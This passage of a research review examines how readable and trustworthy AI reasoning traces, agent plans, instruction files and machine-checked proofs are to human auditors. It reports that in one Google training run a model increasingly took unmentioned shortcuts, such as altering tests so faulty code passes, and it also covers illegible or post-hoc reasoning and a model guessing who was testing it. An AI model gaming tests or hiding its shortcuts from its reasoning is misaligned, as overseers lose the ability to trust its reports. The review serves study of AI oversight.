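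The advantage of medium length may not be real. The three groups contained different questions, with only two or three wrong answers in each, so one unusually easy question could explain it. The low scores are more informative, because even in texts shorter than this paragraph and the last one together, people often failed to notice that the conclusion contradicted the analysis.

No study of any of the three abilities yet covers traces as long as those of current agents, which may work for hours on one task. The longest traces in these experiments have about a hundred steps, and for those the researchers collected users' ratings instead of counting the faults users found. Nobody has measured how quickly readers' accuracy falls as a trace grows.

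*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied people supervising an agent that operates a web browser and lists its plans and actions as it goes. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company gave the agent several tasks, including working out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts at this task ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. None of those three found the right answer.

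A trace can also be wrong about what the agent has done. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the mistake, which was visible only on the website.

In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable. One explained that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A sensible procedure is some evidence that an answer is correct, but an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price.

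Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants found errors faster with this display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

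## What reasoning traces look like when they are measured

People can read only a tiny fraction of the traces that models produce, so researchers use measures that a computer can apply to thousands of them. In some studies, another model grades the text. In others, researchers count features such as repetition, or cut a trace short and see whether a model can finish the work.

### Grading by another model

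Emmons and colleagues have a grading model score each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. The standard for both is the person who asked the question, who should be able to follow the trace and get from it to the answer without working out any important step alone. The instructions to the grader include several more traces about the triangle with sides of 3 and 4:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
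|---|---|---|
| The theorem and the full calculation, in English | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| One line, which computes √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A swimmer sees clouds shaped like the numbers, and a bird sings about 5 | 2 | 2 |

A developer needs both scores, because a one-line trace can be perfectly clear and still leave out most of the work.

To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues damaged good traces on purpose. Legibility scores fell sharply when they rewrote a trace in an invented language or replaced its words with nonsense, and coverage scores fell when they removed an important step. This shows that the grader can detect gross damage, but nobody tested whether people understood the traces that got full marks. A trace also loses no marks for being long or for following a wrong path before the right one, although human readers complained about both.

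### Two verdicts on DeepSeek R1

In October 2025, two papers that used models as graders came to nearly opposite conclusions. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models. When developers train a model for right answers, it attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever worked, whether or not it was readable. Jose reported that DeepSeek R1, its experimental version R1-Zero and the Chinese model QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then gave their answers in normal prose. In one R1 trace on a chemistry question, the reasoning broke down into phrases like "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". Traces were less legible on harder questions and, within the same training approach, in larger models. Claude models' traces were much more legible.

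Emmons and colleagues tested five models, and each scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. R1, one of the five, scored 99.2% and 98.1%. Both studies also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so differences in models or subjects can't fully explain the disagreement.

Much of the illegibility came from how R1 was hosted. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so many companies offer it on their own servers, and some set it up badly. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different company. On Jose's scale, where higher scores mean less legible text, R1's average fell from 4.3 to about 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%. Tidier text alone should not have improved accuracy, so the first company's setup was probably faulty. Jose replied that the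 argument was convincing and that the original paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

The two studies also selected different traces. Emmons and colleagues scored only traces that led to right answers, because they wanted to know whether successful reasoning was visible. In Jose's R1 data, about 70% of the least legible traces led to wrong answers. Excluding every trace that led to a wrong answer would cut the share of highly illegible traces from about 20% to about 10%.

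The scoring prompts probably widened the gap. Emmons and colleagues tell their grader to accept confused reasoning as long as a person can follow it. Jose received feedback that the other grader sometimes gave bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, but considered this a smaller problem than the servers. Scores also depend on the grading model. When Emmons and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B's legibility score dropped from 97.3% to 93.6%.

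In one experiment, Jose tested whether the illegible text in traces helped the model answer correctly. Jose cut traces off where they became illegible and had the model answer from what was left, and accuracy fell by 53%. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later, so the drop doesn't show that the illegible text itself helped. In another test, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall connection between how legible a trace was and whether its answer was right.

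### What a weaker model can use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether small language models could use a stronger model's trace to solve a problem, rather than having a model grade the trace. They showed each of two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the beginning of the trace, then progressively more of it, and each time asked it to finish the problem. A trace scored well if the small model answered correctly from many of these starting points.

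They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 openly available models, covering competition mathematics, graduate science and law-school logic puzzles. They also measured three features that people might expect to make a trace easier to read:

- Length, in sentences and in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.
- Redundancy, the share of sentences that are very similar in meaning to an earlier one. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists.
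- Backtracking, the number of times the trace reverses or changes strategy, as counted by another model.

A trace that consists only of "the answer is 5" does perfectly on all three, which is why the researchers wanted a test of usefulness as well. These are the ranks of five of the 12 models, where 1 is best:

| Model | Accuracy | Short traces | Little redundancy | Little backtracking | Useful to small models |
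|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Long, repetitive traces were generally more useful than short, clean ones. Gemma's traces averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning's 5,716. The extra text evidently includes steps that only a strong model can skip. But length doesn't fully explain the difference, because the usefulness ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length.

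Roytburg and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate models write the least useful traces, but their evidence is weak. GPT-OSS-120B fits the claim, but Kimi K2 and R1 are nearly as accurate and rank first and third for usefulness. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness is −0.35, which could easily be chance with only 12 models.

The researchers then had small models judge whether whole traces were right or wrong, a task closer to an audit. On mathematics, the traces that were useful for finishing a problem were also easier to check. When the errors were ones R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had made themselves, Phi-3-Mini scored 0.85 on R1's traces and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's, where 1 means flagging every wrong trace and no correct ones. On graduate science, once the researchers adjusted for length, a trace's usefulness no longer predicted how well the small models judged it. A reader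 can recheck arithmetic from the page, but checking a claim about a chemical reaction takes knowledge of chemistry, just as checking the severance clause took knowledge of the tax code.

This test distinguishes between traces that grading models score almost the same. Emmons and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B 99.7% for legibility, slightly more than R1, yet its traces helped small models much less than R1's did. But Roytburg and colleagues tested no people, and people may not benefit from the same features. Human readers rated R1's raw traces as exhausting, while fatigue doesn't affect a small model.

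### Where the odd words come from

Badly configured servers can't explain every strange trace, because OpenAI runs its own models and their traces contain some of the strangest text. Its 2025 model o3 wrote lines such as "Let's vantage illusions parted" while working on chemistry. Researchers who tested o3 for deception found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in its traces on science questions as in ordinary web text. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model, reports that in tests by Apollo Research, about 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

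One explanation is that when training rewards only the answer, the wording can drift away from ordinary English, as it does in people's private notes. Some traces that OpenAI released from an earlier stage of o3's training support this. They already contain peculiar terms that the model used with some consistency, such as "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, which it mentioned when guessing who was testing it. Long runs of repeated nonsense were much rarer at that stage and seem to have come mostly from later safety training. Drift can therefore explain the peculiar terms better than the repetition.

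Another explanation is that the model has invented a useful shorthand. Developers often penalize long traces because they cost more to produce, so a model has a reason to abbreviate. The traces of DeepSeek V3.2 look like this at first. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its sentences lose verbs and even spaces as the trace goes on, and it shortens the names:

| Full name | Tokens | Short name | Tokens |
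|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |

The abbreviations save letters, but the penalty applies to tokens. One passage took 92 tokens with abbreviations and 89 with the words written out. If training had shaped the shorthand for efficiency, the abbreviated version should have taken fewer tokens.

The abbreviations make more sense as habits left over from human writing. People working through a puzzle by hand write "Dg" to write less, and models learn from a great deal of such writing. Occasional Chinese words in these traces also suggest habits copied from people. One trace contains 也不知到 where it should have 也不知道, "also don't know". The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so a person typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

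Developers often begin training a new model on the traces of an older one, so the new model may also learn the older one's peculiar phrases along with its reasoning, much as the *pari passu* clause passed from one bond to the next.

Claude models write readable traces, but the reason is unclear. Anthropic trained directly on its models' traces before Claude 4.5, and later models learned from examples that the older ones had written. Their English might be plain because of that training, in which case other models could drift unless somebody prevents it. Or a good starting point might be enough to keep traces readable. Models from several other companies also write fairly ordinary English, but the companies disclose too little about their training to show which explanation is right.

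### Whether the text or the reader is at fault

The German trace about the triangle gets 0 for legibility and full marks for coverage. A German speaker could read it easily, so the low legibility score reflects who asked the question. Some people who study these traces suspect that apparent gibberish is similar, and that its strange words have a structure a patient reader could learn.

R1's worst traces are unlikely to be written in an unfamiliar but useful code. On the questions where the traces were least legible, R1 got 78% of its answers wrong on the first company's servers and 48% wrong on the second's. If the illegible text were a useful code, it should not disappear when the model does better.

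It is harder to tell whether o3's unusual words have a meaning. When asked to work out the meaning of a string of eight words it often uses, including "marinade" and "vantage", o3 tried counting letters, shifting the alphabet and listing synonyms. It then started using the same vocabulary itself and wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, but never mentioned the resemblance. This suggests that the words had no stable meaning for it to report. But a model might be able to use a word in its reasoning that it can't define, as people do with some grammatical words.

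Both sides are probably right about different passages. An informed reader can learn something from "Redwood" about what the model was considering, but the 14th repetition of a phrase probably adds nothing. A researcher could test a doubtful passage by replacing it with a plain-English version of its supposed meaning. If the model reaches the same answer as often with the replacement, but does worse when the passage is deleted, the translation has kept something that mattered to the answer.

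### Readable but uninformative

Perfectly ordinary English can also mislead a reader about what produced the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, quote two remarks from a model's work on a geometry problem:

- "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again."
- "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A."

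The remarks about the setup and about point A look much alike. The first had no effect on the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer, but the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

To measure this, Du and colleagues stopped the model at each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step's importance is the change in that proportion when the step is added:

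importance = (share reaching the answer with the step) − (share reaching it without the step)

If 26 of 50 continuations started just before a step reach the answer, and 47 of 50 started just after it do, the step's importance is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. The researchers counted a step as consequential if it probably changed the share of continuations reaching the answer by more than 0.1 in either direction. In their main set of mathematics problems, fewer than 2% of the steps qualified.

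They then asked language models to pick out these steps from the text alone. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but even the best fell far below the highest score the measurements allowed. Training a model specially for the task helped a good deal when the solution's final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps this model ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with only 8–16% in right ones. Part of this difference may be because the consequential step in wrong solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot.

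In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, people guessed which sentence had affected a later one. Du and colleagues went further by measuring effects on the final answer and using models as readers, which have had far more practice than any person. But most of their traces came from small models with reasoning mode switched off, so the figures may not apply to the long traces of stronger models.

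A step that scores low on this measure can still be essential to the argument. If a strong model would reach the right answer from any point in a proof, every step scores zero, including those a reader needs to check the proof. Like the test by Levy and colleagues, the measure is therefore better suited to explaining an answer than to checking it.

In some traces, no step seems to matter. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 stories in which most people thought the narrator had behaved badly, and asked for a verdict. Without a hint, the model sided with the narrator in 37% of cases, and 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong, it sided with the narrator in 95%, and only 15% of its traces contained such a step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the hint had already determined the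 verdict.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models justify an answer after the fact in ordinary use. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode on. These figures suggest that reasoning models had improved a great deal, at least on the questions tested. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives an impression of transparency but can mislead. That concern remains, because a reader can't tell from the text which traces are the exceptions.

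Training can also make traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes, was supposed to apply to the model's actions, but it also applied to its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the traces would see an apparent success, because openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%.

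Dragan and Popa give this as a reason why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues similarly advise developers not to train models on the legibility and coverage scores. A legibility grader would probably not detect what went wrong in Google's run, because leaving out an admission doesn't make the remaining sentences harder to read. A coverage grader might detect it if the trace no longer explained how the model got its result, but not if the trace plausibly described a different method.

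### Drift and growth

Programs and contracts became hard to follow even though their words kept fairly stable meanings. MULTIPLY has the same effect in the first line of a COBOL program and in the ten-thousandth, and a reader who forgets the rule can look it up. Readers could usually understand individual lines but lost track of how they fit together. When word meanings drift in a reasoning trace, the individual lines can become hard to understand too. Even a 20-word trace can be unreadable if nobody knows what "vantage" means in it, and readers have no standard or definitions clause to consult.

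The two problems therefore need different treatment. Clear markers of scope helped people read nested conditions, but they don't help with words that have no meaning. A glossary might help with a private vocabulary, but it would not have made the invoice program easier to read, because all its words were already familiar.

A long trace can be hard to read because of both its wording and its length. DeepSeek V3.2's sentences become more clipped as its traces go on, so the wording gets worse just as the reader has the most earlier steps to remember. Unlike a program, a trace can also leave out part of what the model did. The model in Google's training run took shortcuts that didn't appear anywhere in its trace.

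## Specifications, instructions and proofs written by AI models

In some programming tools, the model drafts a specification, a plan and a list of tasks for a person to approve before it writes any code. Models also write formal specifications, along with proofs that a proof checker can verify. In both cases, the person can skip most of the code or the proof only if they can tell whether the specification is right.

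### Approving a plan before the code exists

Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both from 2025, work roughly like this. The user types a request, such as "reorder items when stock runs low". The model turns it into requirements, then a technical plan, then tasks small enough for an agent to do one at a time. The user can correct each document before the model goes on to the next. For a small warehouse, the documents might contain:

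| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Requirements | When an item's stock falls to or below its order point, the system shall order more. |
| Plan | A job runs every night, compares each item's stock with its order point, and sends the supplier an order if stock is low. |
| Tasks | Add an order point to each item's record. Write the nightly job. Test it with stock above, at and below the order point. |

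Everything here is reasonable, but the requirement didn't specify how often to order while a delivery is on its way. Under this plan, the supplier receives a new order every night until the goods arrive. The tests won't reveal this, because each runs the job only once. To find the fault, a reviewer has to combine "every night" in the plan with a delivery time that none of the documents mentions.

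A reviewer who notices the omission can fix it by adding "unless an order is already on its way". Such choices get harder to correct once later code relies on them, so there is a good case for asking people to approve a plan before the code is written.

People may not read the plans properly, however. Birgitta Böckeler, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried both tools in 2025. Kiro turned a small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. The agent didn't always follow its documents either. It treated descriptions of existing code as instructions to write it, and so made duplicates. This is one engineer's experience of early tools. Still, the complaint about length is worrying, because the missing phrase about deliveries is an omission, and most readers in the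 experiment on moral verdicts failed to report omissions even in short texts.

### Instruction files that keep growing

Programmers also give agents standing instructions, in files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads at the start of each session. A person or a model can write these files. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of them from 1,925 software projects. The median length was 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and about 336 for OpenAI Codex. Most would fit on a page or two, but one had 329 lines in 74 sections.

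The files grow much as contracts do. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the tool, had changed more than once, often about a day apart. A typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. At that rate, about a dozen changes would double a file of median length. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues manually reviewed 100 changes, they found new instructions in 66, corrections to existing ones in 32 and deletions in only 19.

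A file that grows this way can easily acquire conflicting rules. Suppose an early line is "Run all tests before every commit", and a programmer later adds "Never run the payment tests, because they charge a real card". An agent that follows the first line literally will charge the card. A person who wrote both lines knows which one takes priority, but a new colleague or an agent has to guess.

*Agent READMEs* describes the files as difficult to read, on the basis of a standard formula called Flesch Reading Ease:

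score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The median score, where higher means easier to read, was 42 for Claude Code files, 44 for Copilot and 51 for Codex, roughly college or late high-school level. But the formula is a poor guide to how hard these files are to read. One person rated 100 of them as easy, normal or hard, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the scores (0.19). High-scoring files were mostly flat lists of short commands, while low-scoring files often had the most complete account of how the project worked.

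The warehouse requirement has 16 words and 21 syllables in one sentence, which gives it a score of about 79.6, or "fairly easy". The formula doesn't account for whether the system sends several orders for one delivery, so the score would be the same either way.

The files' omissions may matter more than their style. In a sample of 332 files, about 76% had instructions on testing and 68% described the program's architecture, but only 15% mentioned security.

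The files may not help much. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested agents on three Python projects with and without them and detected no gain in correctness. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points, and larger projects or files written for a specific task might give different results. Supplying only selected parts of the instructions did reduce how often agents needlessly ran a project's whole set of tests. A team could therefore probably delete much of the general advice in its file without making its agent less accurate, and the file's maintainers would have less to read.

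### Reading the theorem instead of the proof

Formal proofs can reduce reading even further. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read those lines to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely.

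However, the checker verifies only that a proof establishes a particular statement, and somebody still has to read the statement. Suppose a person asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that it works. The model begins with this definition in Lean:

```
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs)
```

In words, a program `f` sorts if, for every list `xs` it receives, no number in its output is larger than any number after it. That looks right, and every correct sorting program satisfies it. So does this one:

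```
def quickest (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem quickest_sorts : Sorts quickest := by
  intro xs
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so Lean accepts the proof. The proof really is valid, and a person could study it all day without finding a fault. The fault is in the definition, which doesn't require the output to contain the numbers that were in the input. A better definition adds that condition:

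```
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs) ∧ List.Perm (f xs) xs
```

`List.Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. Since an empty list isn't a rearrangement of [3, 1], nobody can now prove that `quickest` sorts.

The definition's name makes the original fault easier to miss. A reader who sees only the line `theorem quickest_sorts : Sorts quickest` will naturally take `Sorts` in its everyday sense, just as a reader of the invoice program might trust the name APPLY-DISCOUNT. To audit a theorem, a person must look up every definition it uses, and every definition those use, until they reach ones they already trust.

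### What a successful proof rules out

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads an effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example of the opposite mistake in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a two-line attempt to state the theorem in Lean. In words, if a, b and c are natural numbers and the power n is three or more, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ.

A Lean statement that applies Fermat's claim to all natural numbers looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but will never accept a proof of it.

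This definition is too strong, whereas the faulty definition of sorting is too weak. People discover that a statement is too strong to be true when their attempt to prove it fails. If the statement is too weak, the proof is likely to succeed and may even be easier. An auditor can therefore treat a finished proof as good evidence that the statement is not too strong, but not that it is strong enough.

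A statement can also be empty because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation restricted x to natural numbers, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

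The same reasoning helps with statements that nobody has fully read. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

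That is useful evidence, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a proof that every simple group is on the list wouldn't expose an extra entry, or an entry so broad that it covered groups it shouldn't. A person would still have to read the definitions to rule out those errors.

Sometimes the theorem in the formal code isn't the one the paper announces. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but someone who knew only that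 the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

### How much is left to read

How much a person has to read depends on the definitions and hardly at all on the length of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this saves a great deal of reading, because the corrected statement takes only about two lines of Lean and the definitions behind it come from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The Hodge conjecture requires much more reading because Mathlib doesn't yet have the concepts it involves. When Xena published Buzzard's post, a formal version of the statement alone rested on more than 10,000 extra lines.

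A person also has to run the checker, or trust somebody who has. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines, and Buzzard would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checkers can also contain faults. In 2026, Lean's developers repaired one that could have let an invalid proof through. Such faults are a much smaller worry than the definitions, because many people use the same checker and a repair benefits all of them.

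Software usually needs longer statements than number theory does. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved specifications. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 72 hours to read the lines that have to be trusted and about nine working years to read the proofs.

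The checker lets people skip more than 99% of the reading. But the remaining 26,000 lines are still far longer than any text in the experiments on readers, and a mistake in one line could make a security property weaker than it looks. The lines are also dense and technical, so reading each one in ten seconds would be fast.

### What the proofs cover for one software library

The largest such project so far concerns ordinary open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the project produced a billion lines of Rocq, a language similar to Lean. By comparison, experts had needed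 20 person-years to verify a single small operating-system kernel, seL4.

The project started from existing test programs, which feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input up to a size limit, not only the inputs that were tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes and describes what was proved as exiting normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code).

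Suppose one of the libraries opens image files, and a company wants to rely on it. Someone at the company no longer has to read the library's code to find out whether a malicious picture could crash the test program. They still have to read or establish several other things:

- The test program. It calls certain functions in the library, and the proof doesn't cover the functions it never calls.
- The property. A library that turned every photograph into a blank square would satisfy it, as long as it exited normally.
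- The limits. The proof doesn't apply to a file of 80 megabytes, or to a program that runs several tasks at once.
- The model of the computer. Claude's proofs concern a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers and phones have other processors, for which the compiled code is different.
- The version. Claude patched some libraries before proving anything about them, so a company with an older copy may still have the bug.

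This is a short list compared with the code of a typical library, and the proofs for all 123 libraries share one description of the computer, so experts need to check it only once. The proof is also about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But Keles calls the part that people must trust "still huge", because it includes the behaviour of the processor and of Linux. He recommends naming the proved property instead of calling software "formally verified". For the image library, that would be "proved not to crash in this test program on inputs under 64 megabytes", which is less impressive but also less likely to mislead a manager.

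Keles also points out that the effort older projects required was a kind of safeguard. A team that had spent years on a proof was unlikely to have proved something trivial, and other experts reviewed its specification and built on it. These verified systems still had bugs. Now that a model can write a proof in hours, far more proofs exist than experts can review, and a proof is much weaker evidence that somebody thought hard about the statement it proves.

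### Whether models write specifications that match intent

The benchmarks that Tolmach and Klaus collect suggest that models don't write specifications reliably enough for people to read them less carefully. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the figures come from other people's research.

SysMoBench tests whether models can describe existing software in TLA+, a specification language for systems whose parts run at the same time. Specifications written by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only around 46% for agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines, it more or less reproduced the specification in the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. The result passed every check but described little of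 Etcd itself.

Most reviewers would probably miss another error from the same benchmark. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, the servers vote for a leader and can change their votes. The real code keeps only each server's latest vote. The model's specification put the votes in a set, so if server 1 votes for A and then switches to B, the set keeps both votes. "The server stores the votes it receives" is a fair English summary of both versions.

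Models have similar trouble with mathematics. One agent wrote graduate-level statements in Lean that compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time, so roughly a third of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning. In FaithformBench, all the specially trained translation models sometimes turned a false statement into a provable one, and the models that were best at translating correct statements did this most. A user who compares these models only on correct mathematics would choose the one most likely to hide an error.

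Checking a model's work with a second model catches only some of the errors. In a study of model-written specifications for Verus, a tool for checking programs written in Rust, the specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Models used as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

Specifications with these problems can still help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalize part of the company's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by running the program, so it matters little whether the specification that led to it was perfect. The specification has to be right only when people rely on it to show that the program has no bugs.

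### Testing a specification

People test programs by running them on examples, and they can test specifications in a similar way. A tester takes an input and a correct output, alters the output in various ways, and checks that the specification accepts the correct version and rejects the others. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research proposed scoring model-written specifications like this in 2024. For the input [3, 1, 3], three possible specifications of sorting give these results:

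| Output | Numbers in order | In order, with the same values | In order, with each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| [3, 1, 3] | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| [] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [1, 3] | accepted | accepted | rejected |

The last row shows a second fault that a reader might miss after fixing the first. The phrase "the same values" allows a program to drop duplicates. If the numbers are payments and two people are owed the same amount, a program that does this pays only one of them.

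Another method is to alter the specification instead. IronSpec, a research tool from 2024, generates variations of a specification and checks which of them the program still satisfies. For example, a correct sorting program satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be in order, but it also satisfies a stricter one that requires each value to appear as often in the output as in the input. The original specification therefore permits outputs that the program never produces, and a person can then decide whether it should permit them.

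Both methods suit domain experts, who may not be able to read `List.Perm` but can see at once that a payment is missing. Like Gherkin scenarios, though, examples cover only the cases somebody thought to try. If a tester uses only the input [3, 1] and never tries an output with a repeated number, the two stricter specifications give identical results. A tool can generate thousands of inputs and alterations, but it needs a person or a trusted program to identify which outputs are wrong.

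A specification of existing software can be checked against that software. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the program and an executable version of the specification on the same random inputs and looking for differences. With ZooKeeper, any test in which a server changed its vote could show that the program and the specification had stored different votes. The warehouse plan has no program to compare with, but a reviewer can still ask the model what will happen tonight if stock is 40, the order point is 50 and an order went out yesterday.

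### Two ways to check a model's mathematics

In two results from autumn 2026, experts divided the work with a machine in different ways. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that, for a list of n numbers, no method could be much faster than n² steps. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that this assumption is false, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the proof for publication in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The statement of the result is short and every specialist understands it, so the pair spent nearly all their effort on the proof.

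OpenAI supplied a Lean proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, and five outside experts reviewed it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In a statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and hoped to finish very soon.

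The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak. It established that a certain theory exists, but not quite that this theory is Yang–Mills theory, much as the first definition of sorting didn't quite describe sorting. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The construction had been right from the start, but checking the proof of the original theorem could not have shown that.

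Unlike a theorem that has only been checked, a simplified proof lets other researchers learn the idea, apply it elsewhere and perhaps notice a connection with earlier work. But experts can simplify a proof only if they can read all of it, so they can't simplify one of 13 million lines unless a model first shortens it or arranges it for human readers. The committee's method works for a proof of any length, as long as the definitions are short enough for specialists to compare with the standard ones.

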